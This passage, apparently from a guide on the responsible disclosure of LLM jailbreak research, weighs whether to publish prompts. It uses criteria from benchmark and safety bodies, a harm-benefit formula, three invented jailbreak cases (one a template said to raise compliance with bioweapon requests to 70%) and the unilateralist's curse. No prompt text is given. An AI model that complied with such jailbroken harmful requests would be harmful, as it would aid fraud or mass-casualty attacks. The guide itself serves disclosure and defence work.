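| Scalability | Whether people can reuse it many times with little extra work | Templates and code stay private |
| Patchability | Whether anyone can fix every copy of the model | Reviewers can see the evidence, but there is no date for public release |
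| Irreversibility | Whether the author can undo a mistake | The first release contains less, and the team will reconsider for the next version |
| Worst realistic harm | The worst outcome that could plausibly follow | The team considered each subject separately |

The last criterion is the strictest. Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst realistic case, even though a typical person who gets a model to discuss weapons may do nothing with the answer. The case has to be realistic because almost any text could contribute to a disaster through some far-fetched chain of events. For each subject they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also asked how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or materials.

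These questions led MLCommons to different plans for the two subjects that worried it most. For weapons of mass killing, it expects to keep publishing only pooled figures, because knowledge is the main thing attackers lack. It gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because such content has no lawful purpose. But child safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish them in a later version. A severe subject doesn't always justify releasing less detail, because the people who can best use it may be protecting victims.

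Maple and colleagues also adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish a model's results on a particular subject only with margins of error. They could not do so this time. Their judge gives a yes-or-no verdict with no measure of confidence, so any margin would have covered sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. They also had only 24 original requests per subject. If a model complied with six of them, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 12% to 45%. They therefore withheld these results for all eleven subjects, including defamation, where publication would be much less dangerous.

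An independent researcher can easily copy this rule. If she has run five conversations with each model, she can pool the results or report the very wide uncertainty intervals. Either would be better than a list of weak models that looks precise.

A researcher shouldn't copy all of MLCommons's secrecy, because some of it protects the benchmark. Developers could train a model on published test prompts, or tune its answers to a known judge, and raise its score without improving its safeguards. A researcher who doesn't plan to run the same test again has no such reason to hide her grading instructions.

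Maple and colleagues give no weights or cut-offs, so two careful people could apply their criteria to the same prompt and reach different decisions. The research they cite for the criteria is mostly about software vulnerabilities and companies' cybersecurity disclosures, and includes no evidence of what happened after people published particular jailbreaks.

### Where other criteria disagree

Anthropic measures severity differently in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, even if its subject is alarming.

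The tools in question are those available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

An author can't use the scale directly to decide what to publish, because it measures how serious a jailbreak is now, not how much worse publication would make it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for being easy to obtain, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, even though publishing the confidential one may add far more harm. An author could instead score her finding twice, once as a secret and once as if she had published the prompt, and use the difference as a rough measure of how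 much publication would add to its seriousness.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, rates the probability of misuse as well as its impact, each on a five-point scale. The combined ratings place research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work can proceed without restriction, riskier work may continue with its methods or data withheld, and in rare cases the organisation may stop a project.

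RAND's approach lets a low probability of harm offset a large impact. A low probability counts for less if the author considers only the worst realistic harm. That protects an author who has badly underestimated the probability, but a nervous author can imagine a disaster for nearly any prompt and would then publish very little.

The usual starting point also depends on the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what stays private. It is deliberately precautionary, widening access only when there is high confidence about the effects. In computer security, the presumption is closer to favoring disclosure. Anthropic notes that the security community has long believed responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. An author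 therefore needs to know what her prompt helps people do before choosing a sensible default.

Research on which biology questions are dangerous can give an author without specialist training some help in judging how severe a jailbreak is. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote and sorted by hazard. The most dangerous set contains 249 prompts that models should refuse no matter who asks. If a jailbreak works mainly on requests like those, the author has good reason to treat it as severe.

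### A procedure for one person

An author can combine these criteria in six steps:

1. Measure how the prompt changes refusals, subject by subject, or state plainly that nobody has tested it.
2. Write down the worst realistic harm and who could cause it. If many people could die, and lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, publish no more than pooled results for now.
3. Otherwise, consider each level of disclosure in turn, and include it only if the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm.
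4. Check whether a delay or controlled access would provide most of the same benefit.
5. Tell the developers who can fix the problem, and ask someone with no stake in the paper to review the decision.
6. If two levels seem equally good, choose the lower one and set a date to reconsider.

The sixth step follows from irreversibility, since the author can always add more later.

### Comparing harm with benefit

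For the third step, a simple formula helps:

extra harm = m × Δp × h × t

Here m is the number of people who would try to misuse the new material each month, Δp is the rise in each person's chance of success, h is the average harm from a success, and t is the number of months until a fix. All four apply only to what the next level adds. For example, if the author has already decided to describe the method, she should count only the extra misuse that printing the prompt would cause.

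Suppose 20 people a month would try a published prompt, and it would raise each person's chance of committing a successful fraud by one percentage point. If each fraud costs its victim $50,000 and a fix takes six months, the extra harm is 20 × 0.01 × $50,000 × 6, or $60,000. A researcher who values the gains in verification and defence at $100,000 should publish.

The answer changes easily with the estimates. If the fix takes two years, the extra harm rises to $240,000 and she should withhold the prompt. She should also withhold it if the prompt raises the chance of success by three points instead of one, because the harm is then $180,000. If an outside tester could check the claim privately and developers already have the prompt, publication might add only $30,000 of benefit, which is less than even the original $60,000 of harm.

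All these inputs are guesses. No author knows how many readers have bad intentions, and one skilled criminal can do more harm than a hundred curious teenagers, so an average may hide most of the harm. People with far more information also disagree. Two weeks after the US government's directive on Claude Fable 5, the US think tank CNAS (2026) noted that the exact severity of the jailbreak was still contested. The formula is still useful because it shows the author which guess most affects the decision, so she can work on improving that one.

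### Three invented cases

Suppose that three independent researchers make their decisions on 1 November 2026. All their numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Level of release | Verification | Date for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasoning prompt that slightly lowers refusals | Full prompt, if it passes an outside test | A tester compares it with an ordinary instruction on new reasoning questions | 1 December 2026, before the prompt goes online |
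| A reusable template that works on many models and severe harms | Existence of the effect, and results pooled across models | A hash of the template, and an outside test on requests the author hasn't seen | 1 May 2027, for results by model only |
| A recombination of known methods that developers have fixed | Full prompt, without the code that generates variants | Developers confirm success rates before and after the fix, and a tester tries new wordings | 1 February 2027, to retest on new models |

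The first author sends 200 harmful requests to an open-weight model. The model complies with 8 of them without her prompt and 14 with it, a rise from 4% to 7%. If she treats these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly a 1.5-point fall to a 7.5-point rise, so her prompt may have no effect.

She guesses that, over a year, 100 people a month would try to misuse the prompt, and that one extra compliant answer in 50 would lead to a crime costing $20,000. A three-point rise in compliance would then lead to 0.72 extra crimes and $14,400 of harm, or $36,000 of harm at the top of the interval. By comparison, she expects 5,000 honest users to gain about $20 each from better answers, or $100,000 in total.

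The decision depends on her guess about the benefit. If her prompt was only the luckiest of 50 wordings, its advantage will disappear on new questions, and there will be no reason to accept even a small risk, so she waits for the outside test before she publishes. She also reads the six extra compliant answers. If any of them gave real help with a mass-casualty weapon, her prompt would belong with the second case, regardless of the average rise.

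The second author has a template that gets eight models, two of them open-weight, to comply with 70% of requests about biological weapons. He guesses that three people a year would seriously try to use it. He counts five years of attempts, or 15 people, because nobody can repair existing copies of the open-weight models. If the template raises each person's chance of causing a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected extra harm is $15 million. He puts the benefit of public release at only $200,000 because he can share the template privately with the developers and a tester.

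By this estimate he should clearly withhold the template. But if the rise were one in 100 million, the harm would be only $1,500 and he should publish. The break-even point is about one in 750,000, and nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to know whether it is above or below that. The formula is therefore of little use here, and the rule about the worst realistic harm is a better guide.

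He also withholds the results for each model, at least until May. If his reports are still unanswered then, he might publish those results to pressure the developers, as Barton-Cooper did, but he would keep the template private. The pooled results reveal that such a template exists, but this adds little to what is already public, since researchers have reported universal jailbreaks in leading models.

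The third author combined public methods into a prompt that used to work on three hosted models, mostly for fraud. All three developers say they have fixed the weakness, and the prompt fails in all 100 new attempts. By the Wilson formula, that result is still compatible with a success rate of almost 4%.

Since the exact wording rarely works now, most of the remaining risk comes from people who adapt it. The author guesses that 50 people a month would try the prompt for a year, and that it would raise each person's chance of committing a $20,000 fraud by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected harm would then be $12,000, compared with perhaps $40,000 of benefit to people who build and test defences. But if a small change in wording makes the prompt work again, and it raises each person's chance by a full percentage point, the expected harm is $120,000. The tester therefore tries new wordings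 before the author publishes anything.

This is the most disputable of the three decisions. Maple and colleagues would keep the exact prompt private, and so would Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even after a fix. Their caution makes sense for weapons, where one variant that still works could be disastrous. For fraud, it seems excessive if outside testers have tried hard and failed to get the prompt working again, because readers could not check the claim and the public would gain little protection.

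### Deciding alone

The person estimating the benefits and dangers of publishing a prompt is also the one with the most at stake. Someone who has worked on a prompt for months may think it is more original and powerful than it is. She might then publish it because she overestimates the benefit, or keep it secret because she overestimates the danger.

Fear of blame mostly pushes researchers towards secrecy. Journalists can name the author of a published template if a criminal uses it, but if a company never builds a defence because the template was private, nobody will connect the resulting crimes with the researcher's silence. The wish for credit pushes researchers towards release, especially when they suspect that someone else is about to publish. A dated preprint with a hash of the prompt lets them establish their claim without rushing to release the text.

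When several people can each take the same action and each acts on her own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem remains even if every researcher is unbiased and cares only about the public good.

Suppose that N people have independently found the same jailbreak, and that the true value of publishing it is V, a negative number. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero publishes. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the probability that at least one person publishes is:

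1 − F(−V)^N

With V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person publishes by mistake about 16% of the time, even if nobody is careless or selfish. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

People who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by publishing only when they expect a larger benefit. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true value of publishing is uncertain, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If two people could publish, each should do so only when her estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. An author rarely knows how many others have found her prompt, but if it combines familiar techniques, she should assume that others have found it too.

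In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also suggest imagining a majority vote among everyone who could take the action. Barton-Cooper and Pliny, who arrived at similar jailbreaks separately, both kept theirs private, so an author with another such template might expect to lose the vote. The result depends on who gets to vote. In the paper's example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against the leak, but many members of the public might have voted for it. A vote among people who already have a prompt similarly excludes those who want it for defence or better reasoning.

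Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against their principle, since much progress came from people who defied the majority. Taken literally, the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may be a greater danger now than in Galileo's time because scientists are less deferential and win prizes for being first. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to them, makes their concession central to its case for acting alone. The historical argument supports publishing a reasoning prompt fairly well, but it is much weaker for a template that helps people make weapons, because one mistake could outweigh the benefits of many bold decisions.

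A second opinion reduces the risk of a mistaken release, but by how much depends on how the opinions are combined. Suppose the author in the same model publishes only if one other person independently agrees. If the true value is −1, her chance of a mistaken release falls from 16% to about 2.5%. But if the true value is +1, her chance of wrongly withholding the prompt rises from 16% to 29%. With five people who each have a veto, that chance is 58%, because the most pessimistic person decides. If she follows the majority in a group of three, the chance of each mistake is only about 7%.

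These figures hold only if people's errors are independent, so a friend who shares the author's enthusiasm won't help much. It is better to ask someone who understands the possible harm and someone who would want to use the withheld material. The author should ask for their estimates before giving her own. She can often show them her test results and reasoning without the prompt.

### What the preprint should say

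A preprint that leaves out a prompt should include a short disclosure statement covering:

- what the author has withheld, such as the prompt, code, test requests or answers;
- the harm that concerns the author, and whether this is a test result or only a suspicion;
- which developers or institutes the author told, when, and how they responded;
- how others can check the claim, who may ask for access, and when they can expect a reply;
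- any hash of the prompt, and how many such commitments the author has made;
- who reviewed the decision, what they saw, and whether anyone disagreed;
- any payment or confidentiality agreement that limits what the author can say;
- the date for review, and what would change the decision;
- what readers cannot check as a result.

The author should describe the danger in plain terms, since a dramatic warning may attract the wrong readers. For the second invented case, the statement might read:

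The author has withheld the template, the code and all compliant answers. In tests on eight models, the template raised compliance with requests about biological weapons from 3% to 70%. The author reported it to all six developers on 5 October 2026, and four have replied. An outside tester ran it on 40 requests that the author had not seen. The appendix gives her scores and a hash of the template, the only hash he has made. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes may request access, and will receive an answer within 14 days. Three people, including a biologist, reviewed the decision. They saw the results but not the template, and one favoured publishing results by model. The author has received no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. On 1 May 2027 he will decide whether to publish results by model, depending on which developers have fixed the weakness. He does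 not plan to release the template, so readers cannot check whether it is new or why it works.
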